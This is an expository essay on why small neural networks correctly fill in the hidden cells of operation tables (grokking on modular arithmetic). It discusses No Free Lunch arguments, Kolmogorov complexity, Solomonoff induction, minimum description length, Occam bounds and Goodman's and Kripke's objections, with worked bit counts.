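# Simplicity and Kolmogorov complexity as explanations of how learners fill in missing entries of operation tables

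## Why do the visible entries of a table not settle the missing ones?

An operation table is a grid that gives the result a∘b for every pair of symbols a and b, as a school multiplication table does for numbers. When arbitrary symbols replace the numbers and a small neural network sees only part of the table, it can often fill in the rest without error. Since 2022, researchers have used this task to study why networks generalise. One explanation is that the learner picks the simplest operation that fits the visible entries, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can produce. The length of that program is the operation's Kolmogorov complexity. Two theories of inference, Solomonoff induction and the minimum description length principle, lead to much the same choice.

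### A puzzle on five letters

The table below uses five letters and has eight blanks. The row gives the first symbol and the column the second.

| ∘ | d | k | m | r | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | k | m | w | | |
| **k** | | w | r | k | |
| **m** | w | r | d | m | k |
| **r** | | k | m | | w |
| **w** | | d | k | w | |

In the visible entries, wherever r meets k, m or w, the result is the other letter. The grid also looks symmetric about its diagonal (d∘m and m∘d are both w), and no row or column repeats a letter. Extending the first regularity to the blanks gives r∘r = r and r∘d = d∘r = d. Symmetry gives k∘d = m and k∘w = d. If no letter repeats, the remaining blanks are w∘d = d∘w = r and w∘w = m. The finished grid is addition modulo 5 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 5), with r, k, w, d and m standing for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

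A second way of filling in the missing entries fits the visible ones just as well as addition does. In the next table, the letter before each slash comes from addition and the letter after it from the second filling.

| ∘ | d | k | m | r | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | k | m | w | d / r | r / d |
| **k** | m / d | w | r | k | d / m |
| **m** | w | r | d | m | k |
| **r** | d / r | k | m | r / d | w |
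| **w** | r / m | d | k | w | m / r |

The rival agrees with addition on all 17 visible entries and also has each letter exactly once in every row and column. It lacks the symmetry (k∘d is now d, while d∘k is m), and r no longer leaves d unchanged, but no visible entry rules out either difference. A completion is any way of filling the hidden cells without changing the visible ones. With five choices for each of the eight hidden cells, this puzzle has 5⁸ = 390,625 completions. Of these, only addition and the rival have each letter exactly once in every row and column.

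Algebra has names for the regularities that addition has and the rival lacks. An operation is commutative if the order of the two symbols makes no difference, as with 2 + 4 = 4 + 2. It is associative if it makes no difference where the brackets go, as with (1 + 1) + 3 = 1 + (1 + 3). Subtraction is not commutative, nor is it associative, since (4 − 2) − 1 is 1 but 4 − (2 − 1) is 3. The rival is not associative either, since (k∘k)∘d is m but k∘(k∘d) is d.

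A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element, which changes nothing, and an inverse for every element, which combines with it to give the identity. Addition modulo 5 is a group, with 0 as the identity and 2 and 3 as each other's inverses. Mathematicians call a group's operation table its Cayley table. A group need not be commutative. The group S₅ consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one after another, and the order matters. Even with three objects A, B, C, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB.

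### The experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave neural networks this kind of puzzle on a larger scale. They used a dozen operations, most in arithmetic modulo 97 and the rest on S₅, and wrote each cell of a table as an equation a∘b = c. Each equation consists of five tokens, the indivisible units of the network's input. Every number has its own token, so the network receives no digits and nothing in its input marks 12 as closer to 13 than to 80. For each run, they trained the network on a random share of the equations, the training fraction, and held out the rest for validation. They scored only the answer c. Because the table is finite, they could check every held-out cell, an advantage of modular arithmetic that *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) also points out.

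Power and colleagues note that some operations that look different become the same task for a learner that sees arbitrary tokens instead of digits. Modulo 5, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the multiplication table for these numbers is the addition table modulo 4 with different names. The same holds for multiplication modulo 97 without zero and addition modulo 96.

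The network was a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had 2 layers, a width of 128 and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in the network's formula, which takes the tokens a, ∘, b and = and returns a probability for each symbol that might come next. Training uses none of the held-out equations. It starts from random parameters and repeats one step thousands of times. In each step, the training program computes the network's answers on a batch of training equations and calculates a penalty, called the loss, which grows as the probability of the right answer falls. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

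Networks that have only memorised and networks that generalise both get their training equations right, but only those that generalise also get the held-out equations right. With 97 symbols, a network that has only memorised gets about 1 per cent of the held-out equations right, which is no better than chance.

Many of the experiments add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fixed proportion at each step, so a parameter stays large only if the training equations keep increasing it. Power and colleagues usually set the proportion to one thousandth, which halves a parameter in about 700 steps if nothing else changes it. On S₅, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried.

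The amount of weight decay matters, though. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand small networks on a simpler task with strings of 0s and 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised. With more, they memorised first and generalised later, and with more still, they generalised from the start. With too much, they learned nothing.

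### Counting the completions

The result for the five-letter puzzle holds for any table. In a table with k symbols and h hidden cells, each hidden cell can hold any of the k symbols regardless of the others, so there are kʰ completions. If we fix the symbol in one hidden cell, the other h − 1 cells are still free, which leaves kʰ⁻¹ completions, whichever symbol we fixed. Each symbol therefore appears in that cell in exactly 1/k of the completions. In the puzzle, 78,125 completions have d at w∘w, and the same number have each of the other four letters there.

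In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this for any function from one finite set to another, as an elementary form of the No Free Lunch theorems. Roughly, these theorems establish that no learning method beats another on average over every problem it could face.

The table for addition modulo 97, which is used in real experiments, has 97² = 9,409 cells. If about half of them, 4,704, are hidden, there are 97⁴⁷⁰⁴, or about 10⁹³⁴⁶, ways to complete the visible half. One of these completions is the addition table, and nearly all the rest have no pattern in the hidden half. Liu (2023) makes the same point in *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* about the set of all N^(N²) tables on N symbols, most of which are random.

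A learner with no preferences gives every possible table the same probability before it sees any entries, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The visible entries eliminate every table that contradicts them and leave the remaining tables equally probable. Each of the 97 possible values fills a given hidden cell in 1/97 of the remaining tables, so its probability stays at 1/97. Even after seeing 9,408 of the 9,409 entries, the learner gives each value in the last cell a probability of 1/97.

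Any fixed procedure, whether or not it uses probabilities, makes the same guess for all completions of the same visible entries. Its guess for a given cell is right in one of every 97 completions, so every procedure scores at chance level when averaged over completions. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with an entry for every possible target function. A learner therefore does well to the extent that its preferences match the problems it meets.

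If the learner considers only a small family of rules, few of them could fit the visible entries by accident, but size alone gives no reason to choose that family over another equally small one. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example modulo 19, in which a function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious rule is x itself, one of the 361 rules of the form ax + b. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three points, and it sends 0 to 9. This rule belongs to another family of 361, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x².

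Experience with earlier tables does not settle the missing entries either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to a sequence of tables, which can be treated as one long table whose entries are themselves tables. Among all the ways of continuing the sequence, every possible next table occurs equally often. So even if a hundred complete tables have all been groups, a learner that expects the next one to be a group already prefers some sequences to others.

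So a learner that fills in hidden cells reliably must have an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one completion to another when both fit the visible entries. The argument leaves open which bias that is, and whether the average over all tables matters, since the tables people write down are hardly a random sample. On the second question, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that a preference for answers of low complexity is enough to learn them.

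### Grokking

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97, where a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Division by 0 is impossible, so the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells, and the network trained on half of them. Its accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it showed very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000 and reached near perfect accuracy only at around step 1,000,000. In between, the loss on the held-out half rose before it fell. Power and colleagues used the name grokking for generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training entries perfectly.

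In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result for division modulo 97, using the same type of network, half the table and eight random starting points. All eight runs generalised, after a median of 1,255,000 steps. With a little weight decay (0.03, where Power and colleagues usually used 1), the median fell to 98,000. Stronger decay goes with much faster generalisation. For addition modulo 97 with weight decay 1 and half the table shown, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports about 2,900 steps to 90 per cent accuracy on the hidden half. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) needed about 3,400 steps to reach 99 per cent on modular addition with 40 per cent shown. These two set-ups differ from the division runs in more than weight decay,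 so the comparison is only rough.

The long delay before networks generalise has attracted most of the attention, but it is a separate puzzle from the choice of completion. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces the delay to the way networks scale up their outputs during training. Once a network gets every training answer right, this scaling can keep lowering the loss without changing any prediction. Eventually the outputs differ so much in size that rounding errors stop learning altogether. When Prieto and colleagues removed the scaling component from each training step, their networks generalised quickly. They also eliminated the delay by representing each number with a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own separate input. These changes explain why a network generalises late or early, but not why it arrives at the addition table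 when some 10⁹³⁴⁶ other completions fit the same data.

Limited capacity does not explain why the networks fill in the missing entries correctly either, because a network of this size can evidently store entries that follow no rule. Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with those of other, randomly chosen equations. The networks still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, including the false answers, and up to 1,000 such errors did little harm to generalisation. Weight decay cannot be the whole reason, because the million-step division run did not use it.

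### Advice or description

The simplicity proposal is that, of the operations that fit the visible entries, the learner ends up with the simplest. In the five-letter puzzle, this would favour addition, because a program for adding and taking remainders is shorter than a program for the rival operation, which apparently needs a list of exceptions. The proposal can mean two things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

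The first reading is advice that someone who wants to predict hidden entries should favour operations with short programs. This advice could be sound even if no trained neural network worked this way. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a version of it. They admit that no computer can carry out the ideal method, but argue that it still sets the standard for methods that a computer can carry out.

On the second reading, the proposal is that training leads networks, for reasons still to be found, to completions with short programs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, hold a view of this kind. They attribute the sudden generalisation on four operations modulo 97 to a spontaneous simplification of the network's internal structure. This is an empirical claim, and it can fail in ways that the advice cannot. A network might complete the addition table for reasons unrelated to program length,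 or it might fail to learn an operation that has a very short program. One candidate for the second case is x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which takes a single line to write. Power and colleagues never got their network to generalise on it within their training budget, even when the network was shown 95 per cent of the table.

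## How is the simplest operation defined, and how does it predict?

### Kolmogorov complexity

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) define Kolmogorov complexity, or K, for both strings and functions in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. The K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes its value for any input. An operation table fits both definitions, because a program that computes a∘b needs only a short loop to print the whole grid. The idea has three inventors, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* credits Chaitin with a proper definition.

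The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the definition needs a fixed reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Its programs are strings of 0s and 1s. Each program marks its own end, so no complete program is the beginning of another.

This last condition links lengths to probabilities. Suppose someone writes a program by flipping a coin for each bit and stops once the program is complete. The chance of getting one particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. Since the flips can't produce two programs at once, these chances add up to at most 1, which is known as the Kraft inequality. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, use it to get lengths from probabilities. For any set of probabilities, some code uses −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p (ignoring rounding). An item with probability 1/97 takes log₂ 97, or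 about 6.6, bits.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets U run programs written for V. Putting it in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the interpreter's length. The same argument works with the machines exchanged. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x, so it matters less as objects become more complex. For a single table of fixed size, however, c can be larger than the difference in complexity between two completions, which is the basis of the main objection to K.

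### The addition table in bits

The worked example in this section is addition modulo 97 with arbitrary symbols. Its bit counts are direct calculations, not published results, and the program's length is assumed to be 200 bits, the size of 25 characters of ordinary text.

| What to write down | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 9,409 cells, one by one (9,409 × log₂ 97) | about 62,100 |
| Half the cells (4,704 × log₂ 97) | about 31,000 |
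| A program for addition modulo 97 | 200 (assumed) |
| A key giving the number for each symbol (log₂ 97!) | about 505 |
| Program and key together | about 705 |

The program needs the key because the symbols are arbitrary. There are 97! ways to match 97 symbols with 97 numbers, and specifying one of them takes about 505 bits. Most of the description therefore specifies which symbol stands for which number, rather than the operation. This is slightly more than necessary, because multiplying every number in the key by the same factor from 1 to 96 leaves the table unchanged. Each table therefore has 96 equivalent keys, and a code that did not distinguish between them could save 6.6 bits.

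A better program couldn't shorten this description very far. The keys produce 97!/96 different tables, or about 2⁴⁹⁸, while fewer than 2⁴⁸⁸ programs are shorter than 488 bits. If someone fixes the machine first and then draws a key at random, the chance that the table has a program shorter than 488 bits is less than one in a thousand. On any machine that can do the addition in 200 bits, K therefore lies between 488 and 705 bits for nearly every key.

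The five-letter puzzle is too small for a 200-bit addition program to shorten its description, because listing all 25 cells takes only 58 bits. Addition has an advantage under K here only if the machine can add with a much shorter program.

### Why no program computes K

Running every program, shortest first, until one prints the table is not a reliable way to find K, because some programs run forever. Alan Turing proved that no general method exists for determining which ones do (the halting problem), so a short program can't be ruled out just because it has run for a year without printing the table.

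No program can compute K for every table. Suppose one could, and that it was c bits long. A second program could then go through all tables in order, use the first program to compute K for each, and print the first table with K above c + 10,000. Such a table exists, because there are only finitely many programs up to that length. The second program consists of the first one, the number 10,000 and a few instructions, so it is shorter than c + 10,000 bits. But it prints a table whose shortest program is longer than c + 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

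Finding a program gives an upper bound on K, such as the 705 bits for modular addition. Shaw and colleagues also describe a version of K that a computer can calculate, which considers only programs that finish within set limits on time and memory. As these limits rise, the value falls towards K, up to the constant in the invariance theorem.

### Letting every program vote

*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) based a sequence's prior probability on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. In this universal prior, a program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, and a table's prior probability is the total weight of all programs that print it. This equals the chance that the machine will print the table when fed random coin flips. The paper explored the idea mostly informally, with few rigorous results.

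Solomonoff induction uses this prior to predict. It combines the continuations predicted by all programs that fit the data, weighting each prediction by its program's weight. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2008) also covers operator induction, which is the form of the problem that hidden cells pose. The data are unordered question–answer pairs, and the task is to answer a new question. For a table, the question is a pair of symbols (a, b) and the answer is a∘b. Programs may give either probabilities or definite answers. After n pairs, a program's weight is its original weight multiplied by the probabilities it gave to the n correct answers, so a program that gives definite answers has zero weight after its first mistake.

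We can measure how well such a mixture predicts by its loss on each cell, which is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct symbol. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and 6.6 bits if it was 1/97, as in a uniform guess among 97 symbols. If a predictor receives the correct symbol for each cell before predicting the next, its losses add up to −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the whole sequence of answers.

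Now take one predictor with weight w, which gives the whole sequence probability p. The mixture's probability for the sequence is the sum of weight times probability over all predictors. The term for this predictor is w × p and no term is negative, so the sum is at least w × p. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the predictor + log₂(1/w).

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary. Using the mixture instead of choosing a good predictor in advance adds at most log₂(1/w) bits over the whole sequence, however long it is.

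For the modulo-97 table, the program with the correct key makes no errors and has weight 2⁻⁷⁰⁵, so the mixture loses at most 705 bits over all 9,409 cells. Uniform guessing loses 62,100 bits. The mixture loses more than 1 bit on any cell where it gives the correct symbol a probability below one half, so there are fewer than 705 such cells.

The network experiments never reveal the hidden cells, and a limit on total loss does not determine when the losses occur. But if the cells come in random order, the next one is always a random hidden cell, however many are visible, so the limit also covers predictions for hidden cells. Averaged over all training fractions, the expected loss on a random hidden cell is at most 705/9,409, or 0.075 bits, which is the loss from giving the right symbol a probability of 95 per cent. This average includes the earliest predictions, when the mixture can hardly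 do better than chance, so the expected loss on later predictions must average less than 0.075 bits.

Solomonoff's theorem for operator induction assumes that some probabilistic process with a description of k bits produces the answers. The expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over every symbol of every answer, then total less than k ln 2. For k = 705, this bound is about 489, no matter how many questions follow. Solomonoff considers the objection that a system trained on questions about algebra will fail when the questions turn to linguistics. The theorem allows for such failures, because a process that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, and the larger k allows more total error.

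No computer can carry out the full vote. Ebtekar and colleagues recall a reason that goes beyond the halting problem. For any computable predictor, another program can compute its next prediction and output the opposite every time. This program is not much longer than the predictor, so no computable method does well on every computable sequence. In practice, Solomonoff recommends finding a set of programs with as much total weight as possible in the time available. Nobody can know whether a given program is the heaviest, since a shorter one may still be found.

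### Minimum description length

Jorma Rissanen reached a similar rule from statistics. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), Rissanen observed that the number of digits it takes to write down a series of measurements depends on the model behind the code. Minimising that number selects both the structure of the model and the values of its parameters. This is the minimum description length principle, or MDL. In its original two-part form, it chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

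L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number that describe the data D once the hypothesis is known.

Shaw and colleagues explain the two parts with a sender and a receiver who both know the questions, which for a table means knowing which cells are visible. The sender first transmits a hypothesis, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the answers. If the hypothesis is addition with the correct key, the first part takes 705 bits and the second takes none. If the hypothesis is that every symbol is equally likely in every cell, the first part is tiny and the second takes 6.6 bits per visible cell.

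L(H) need not be Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Roos treat the version that uses K as an "ideal" relative of MDL, whereas statisticians normally choose a code that suits their problem and that a computer can handle. They also report that the two-part form no longer has a special status. A single code for the data can replace it. The Bayesian mixture is one such code because its total loss is a code length.

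This gives three rules for filling in a table.

| Rule | What counts | Prediction for a hidden cell |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | Programs that reproduce every visible entry | The answer of the shortest one |
| Vote | All programs, including those that give probabilities | Each symbol's share of the total weight |
| Shortest total description | Hypotheses, whether or not they explain every entry | The answer of the hypothesis with the smallest L(H) + L(D \| H) |

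With enough clean data from a simple operation, all three rules give the same answer. When hypotheses explain every visible entry, their L(D | H) is zero, so the third rule compares only their program lengths, as the first does. Shaw and colleagues note that minimising the two-part length, as the third rule does, means choosing the hypothesis that is most probable given the data, which is the one with the greatest weight in the vote. The vote also counts the other hypotheses, which matters when several have similar weights.

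The rules also differ in what their users must believe, since someone can follow MDL without believing that the world is simple. Grünwald and Roos explain that a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a high prior probability considers it likely to be true. An MDL user who gives it a short code may only hope that it will predict well from little data, while expecting a more complicated hypothesis to predict better once there is more data.

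### From break-even to identification

Each visible cell takes 6.6 bits to list, while the rule takes 705 bits however many cells are visible. The rule is the shorter description once about 107 cells, or 1.1 per cent of the table, are visible. At that point, the rule and uniform guessing have roughly equal weight in the vote, if we ignore the few bits that describe uniform guessing. Each further cell that agrees with addition multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 97, so after ten more such cells the odds are about 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1.

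This only shows that a rule describes the visible cells better than a list does. Other rules of the same length may describe them equally well, including addition with a slightly different key. When 107 cells are drawn at random, on average three or four of the 97 symbols never appear as a row, column or result. Swapping the numbers of two absent symbols changes about 6 per cent of the full table, but it doesn't change the key's length or its fit to the visible cells. The shortest-program rule must choose between the tied keys arbitrarily. The vote divides its weight among them, so its predictions are uncertain for cells that involve the absent symbols but can still be confident for many others.

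To pin down every symbol's role, the visible cells must supply enough equations. If v(a) is the unknown number behind symbol a, the cell a∘b = c gives

v(a) + v(b) = v(c) modulo 97.

There are 97 unknowns, but multiplying them all by a common factor leaves the table unchanged, so 96 independent equations are enough. A random sample of 107 cells usually contains fewer than that, because some symbols are missing and some equations follow from the others. With about 300 cells, or 3 per cent of the table, the chance that any symbol is still missing falls below 1 per cent. The networks in the best-known experiments were trained on far more cells than this.

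All this assumes the learner can find the right key among 97! possibilities. Neither K nor the vote includes search time, so the break-even point concerns the information in the visible cells, not the computation needed to extract it.

### The Occam bound

Learning theory offers a guarantee that covers every rule at once, near-copies included. Blumer and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, proved that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is enough for learning in Leslie Valiant's sense. In that sense, a learner must with high probability reach a low error on new examples. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the weighted form. Fix a code for rules, then draw m examples independently. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most

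(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where K is the length of the rule in bits. A longer rule can also fit the data, but it has a weaker guarantee.

A rule that errs on a fraction ε of all cases fits m independent examples by luck with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). For each rule, the proof sets an allowance of δ × 2^(−K) for this probability, so longer rules have a smaller allowance. Setting e^(−εm) equal to the allowance and solving for ε gives the formula. By the Kraft inequality, the allowances of all the rules add up to at most δ.

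K in this formula can be the description length under any self-delimiting code that the learner fixes before seeing the data, so the 705-bit description can be used in place of the true Kolmogorov complexity. With m = 4,704 visible cells and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error rate is (489 + 4.6)/4,704, or about 10 per cent, compared with an error rate of 99 per cent for uniform guessing.

Independent sampling is an approximation here, because the experiments draw each cell at most once. The 10 per cent also refers to the whole table, while a rule that fits the visible half can be wrong only in the hidden half. A direct count avoids both problems. A rule that is wrong in B cells fits the visible half only if all B cells are hidden, which has a probability of at most about 2^(−B). With the same allowance as before, a 705-bit rule that fits can be wrong in no more than about 710 cells, or 15 per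 cent of the hidden half.

The guarantee is much weaker than the actual result, since addition with the correct key makes no errors. At the break-even point of 107 cells, the formula gives an error limit above 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The limit drops below 100 per cent at about 490 cells. Langford proves that the general bound can't be made much tighter without further information about the problem. For tables, the symbol equations provide such information, and they identify the key from far fewer cells than the general bound needs to guarantee a low error.

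Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts the bound but argues that it holds because short programs are few, not because they are simple. Suppose a learner numbers all rules and considers only those whose numbers have the form m^(m^m), with m a prime no larger than the number of examples. Nearly all of these rules are long and complicated, but there are so few of them that one that fits all the data probably has a low error too.

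The proof supports Shalizi on this point, because it uses only the facts that the weights add up to at most 1 and that the learner chose them in advance. It doesn't guarantee that the learner will find a rule that fits. For the modulo-97 table, almost certainly no rule on Shalizi's list fits the visible half, while a learner that searches short programs finds one at 705 bits. So the bound justifies trusting a short rule once it has fitted the data, but we need a separate reason to expect that a short rule will fit. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, likewise warn that the original papers could easily lead readers to mistake these results for a justification of Occam's razor, even though they apply only to noiseless, independent examples.

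### A random table and a table with one altered cell

If someone fills all 9,409 cells by drawing symbols at random, the table's shortest description is almost certainly close to 62,100 bits, the length of the full list. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description even 10 bits shorter than the list, because there are too few short programs to describe more of them. A random table could have a 705-bit description, but the probability is below 2^(−61,000).

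When half of such a table is visible, the best two-part description is the hypothesis that all 97 symbols are equally likely in every cell, followed by a list of the visible entries. A rival hypothesis might include the visible entries and put the same symbol in every other cell, but it would also have to specify which cells are visible, which takes about another 9,400 bits. The uniform hypothesis therefore outweighs that rival in the vote by a factor of about 2^9,400, and each symbol keeps a probability close to 1/97 in every hidden cell.

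If the shortest-program rule has to choose a program that fills the whole grid, it gives a definite answer for every hidden cell, and about 1 in 97 of those answers is right. The vote is no more accurate, but it is better in one respect, because its probabilities reflect how uncertain the answers are.

Describing a change to one cell of the addition table takes about 20 bits, with log₂ 9,409 for the cell's position and log₂ 96 for the new symbol. If the changed cell is visible, plain addition no longer fits, but "addition, except in this cell" does, and it takes only 725 bits. That is still more than 30,000 bits shorter than listing the visible half, and it gives the same answers as addition in every hidden cell. Under two-part MDL, it makes almost no difference whether the exception is counted as part of the hypothesis or as data the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

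If the altered cell is hidden, all three rules get it wrong. The visible entries fit plain addition perfectly and contain no evidence of the alteration, and every rule with an exception is about 20 bits longer. The 96 possible alterations of a given cell together have about 1/9,409 of the weight of plain addition, so the vote gives addition's answer a probability of about 99.99 per cent.

A rule with many exceptions can still be shorter than a plain list of the entries. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,704 visible entries are false. Marking which ones takes about 3,500 bits and giving their symbols about 6,600, so the rule with its exceptions takes about 10,800 bits, compared with 31,000 for the plain list. A learner that minimises description length would therefore keep addition and treat the false entries as exceptions. The networks of Power and colleagues behaved similarly, fitting up to 1,000 false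 answers with little harm to their answers elsewhere, though that alone doesn't show that program length guided them.

Learning theorists call a class of rules closed under exception lists if adding a finite list of corrections to any rule in the class gives another rule in the class. Keinath-Esmail (2023) recounts in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* that Board and Pitt proved a partial converse of Blumer and colleagues' result for these classes in 1990. If any method can learn such a class, then so can a method that compresses its data into a short hypothesis. The idea is to run the successful learner and then append a list of its remaining mistakes, which is short because a successful learner makes few.

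## Simple in which language?

The lengths in the last section hold for a machine on which a program for addition modulo 97 takes 200 bits. Other universal machines give other lengths, and the constant in the invariance theorem can exceed the 62,100 bits needed to list the whole table.

### A machine that favours the wrong table

For the five-letter puzzle, we can start with any universal machine U and build a second machine, V, that first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, V prints the rival table and stops. If it is 1, V runs the rest of the program exactly as U would. V is universal because it can run every program for U with one extra bit at the front. On V, the rival is 1 bit long, and addition is one bit longer than on U. Anyone who uses V and picks the simplest completion will fill in the rival.

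The same construction works modulo 97. The rival table matches addition in the visible half and has random symbols in the hidden half. Describing it takes about 41,000 bits on U (705 for addition with its key, about 9,400 to mark the hidden cells and 31,000 for their symbols), but only 1 bit on V. An interpreter that lets U run V's programs has to contain the rival, so the constant for these two machines is also about 41,000 bits. In the vote on V, the rival outweighs addition by a factor of about 2^700. Both tables fit every visible entry, so the visible entries can't change that factor.

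Using V barely changes Solomonoff's guarantee. Addition has a weight of 2^(−706) on V instead of 2^(−705), so the limit on the total loss over the whole table rises by only one bit. But that limit assumes feedback after every prediction. At the first hidden cell where the rival is wrong, the vote on V loses about 700 bits, but the feedback rules out the rival and the vote predicts addition from then on. In the network experiments the hidden cells stay hidden, so this correction never happens.

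V's builder did have to know which cells would be visible. If the builder fixes V first and someone then draws the visible half at random, the rival almost certainly contradicts a visible cell. But even a machine chosen in advance can keep the vote from choosing addition. Suppose W has a one-bit program that gives every symbol a probability of 1/97 in every cell, and all its other programs begin with 40,000 ones. Addition then takes about 40,700 bits. Whichever half of the table is visible, it favours addition over uniform guessing by only 31,000 bits, so the vote on W still guesses uniformly. The vote switches to addition once about 6,170 cells, nearly two thirds of the table, are visible.

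### Grue and quus

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with the colour word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements imply different colours for every other emerald.

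Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. His example was "bleen", which swaps the two colours. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before t and bleen otherwise, so their definition of our word would contain the date. Goodman's own solution was to prefer entrenched words, those that people have often used in earlier predictions.

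Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) describes an operation called quus, which gives x + y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition, and a sceptic can ask why the answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 instead of 5. If the visible part of the modulo-97 table consists of the 3,249 cells with both numbers below 57, quus is a completion that puts 5 in the other 6,160.

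In an ordinary programming language, a program for quus is longer than one for addition because it needs an "if". But a language could instead have as its basic operations quus and a partner that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and the sum otherwise. Addition would then need the longer program, because it would have to use an "if" to combine the two.

Kripke did not think that simplicity answers the sceptic. The sceptic asks what fact makes it true that the person meant addition, and simplicity can help to choose between claims only once their meaning is clear. That problem doesn't arise for a table, because the experimenter has the hidden half and can check, but Goodman's problem still does.

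Networks can learn some operations whose definitions contain an "if". Power and colleagues got networks to generalise on an operation that is division modulo 97 when the second number is odd and subtraction when it is even. The visible cells for this operation, unlike those for quus, include examples of both parts.

### Two families of 361 rules

The modulo-19 example from Ebtekar and colleagues puts the problem in terms of polynomials. Its two competing rules, the obvious one and the cubic, are

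f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The product is zero at the three observed points, 4, 8 and 11, and nowhere else.

Modulo 19, f₁ and f₂ each belong to a family of 361 rules in which no other rule fits the three points. The family is ax + b for f₁ and x³ − 4x² + ax + b for f₂. A standard warning in statistics is that a large family of rules will contain something that fits almost any data. This seems to count against f₂ when it is grouped instead with all 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, 19 of which pass through the three points.

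Both families are equally likely to fit three observations by chance, because in each, two observations determine a and b, and the third then agrees one time in 19. The cubic family still looks tailored to the data, and in a precise sense it is. One of its members can match f₁ at three points only if those points add up to 4 modulo 19, as 4, 8 and 11 do, and only one in 19 sets of three inputs meets this condition. But the same condition applies to the linear family. If the data come from f₂, a rule of the form ax + b can match them at three points only if the points add up to 4 modulo 19.

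Low degree isn't a general measure of simplicity either. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the rule that rounds x down to a multiple of 10, which is easy to describe but is fitted very badly by low-degree polynomials.

### What the critics conclude

Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, uses a similar symmetry against the theorem of Blumer and colleagues. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem that, on the usual reading, would justify favouring more complex hypotheses. On Herrmann's account, learning works when the learner considers few enough hypotheses and one of them is approximately correct. An unstated assumption about how similar the hypotheses are to one another ensures that one is approximately correct, and simplicity contributes nothing.

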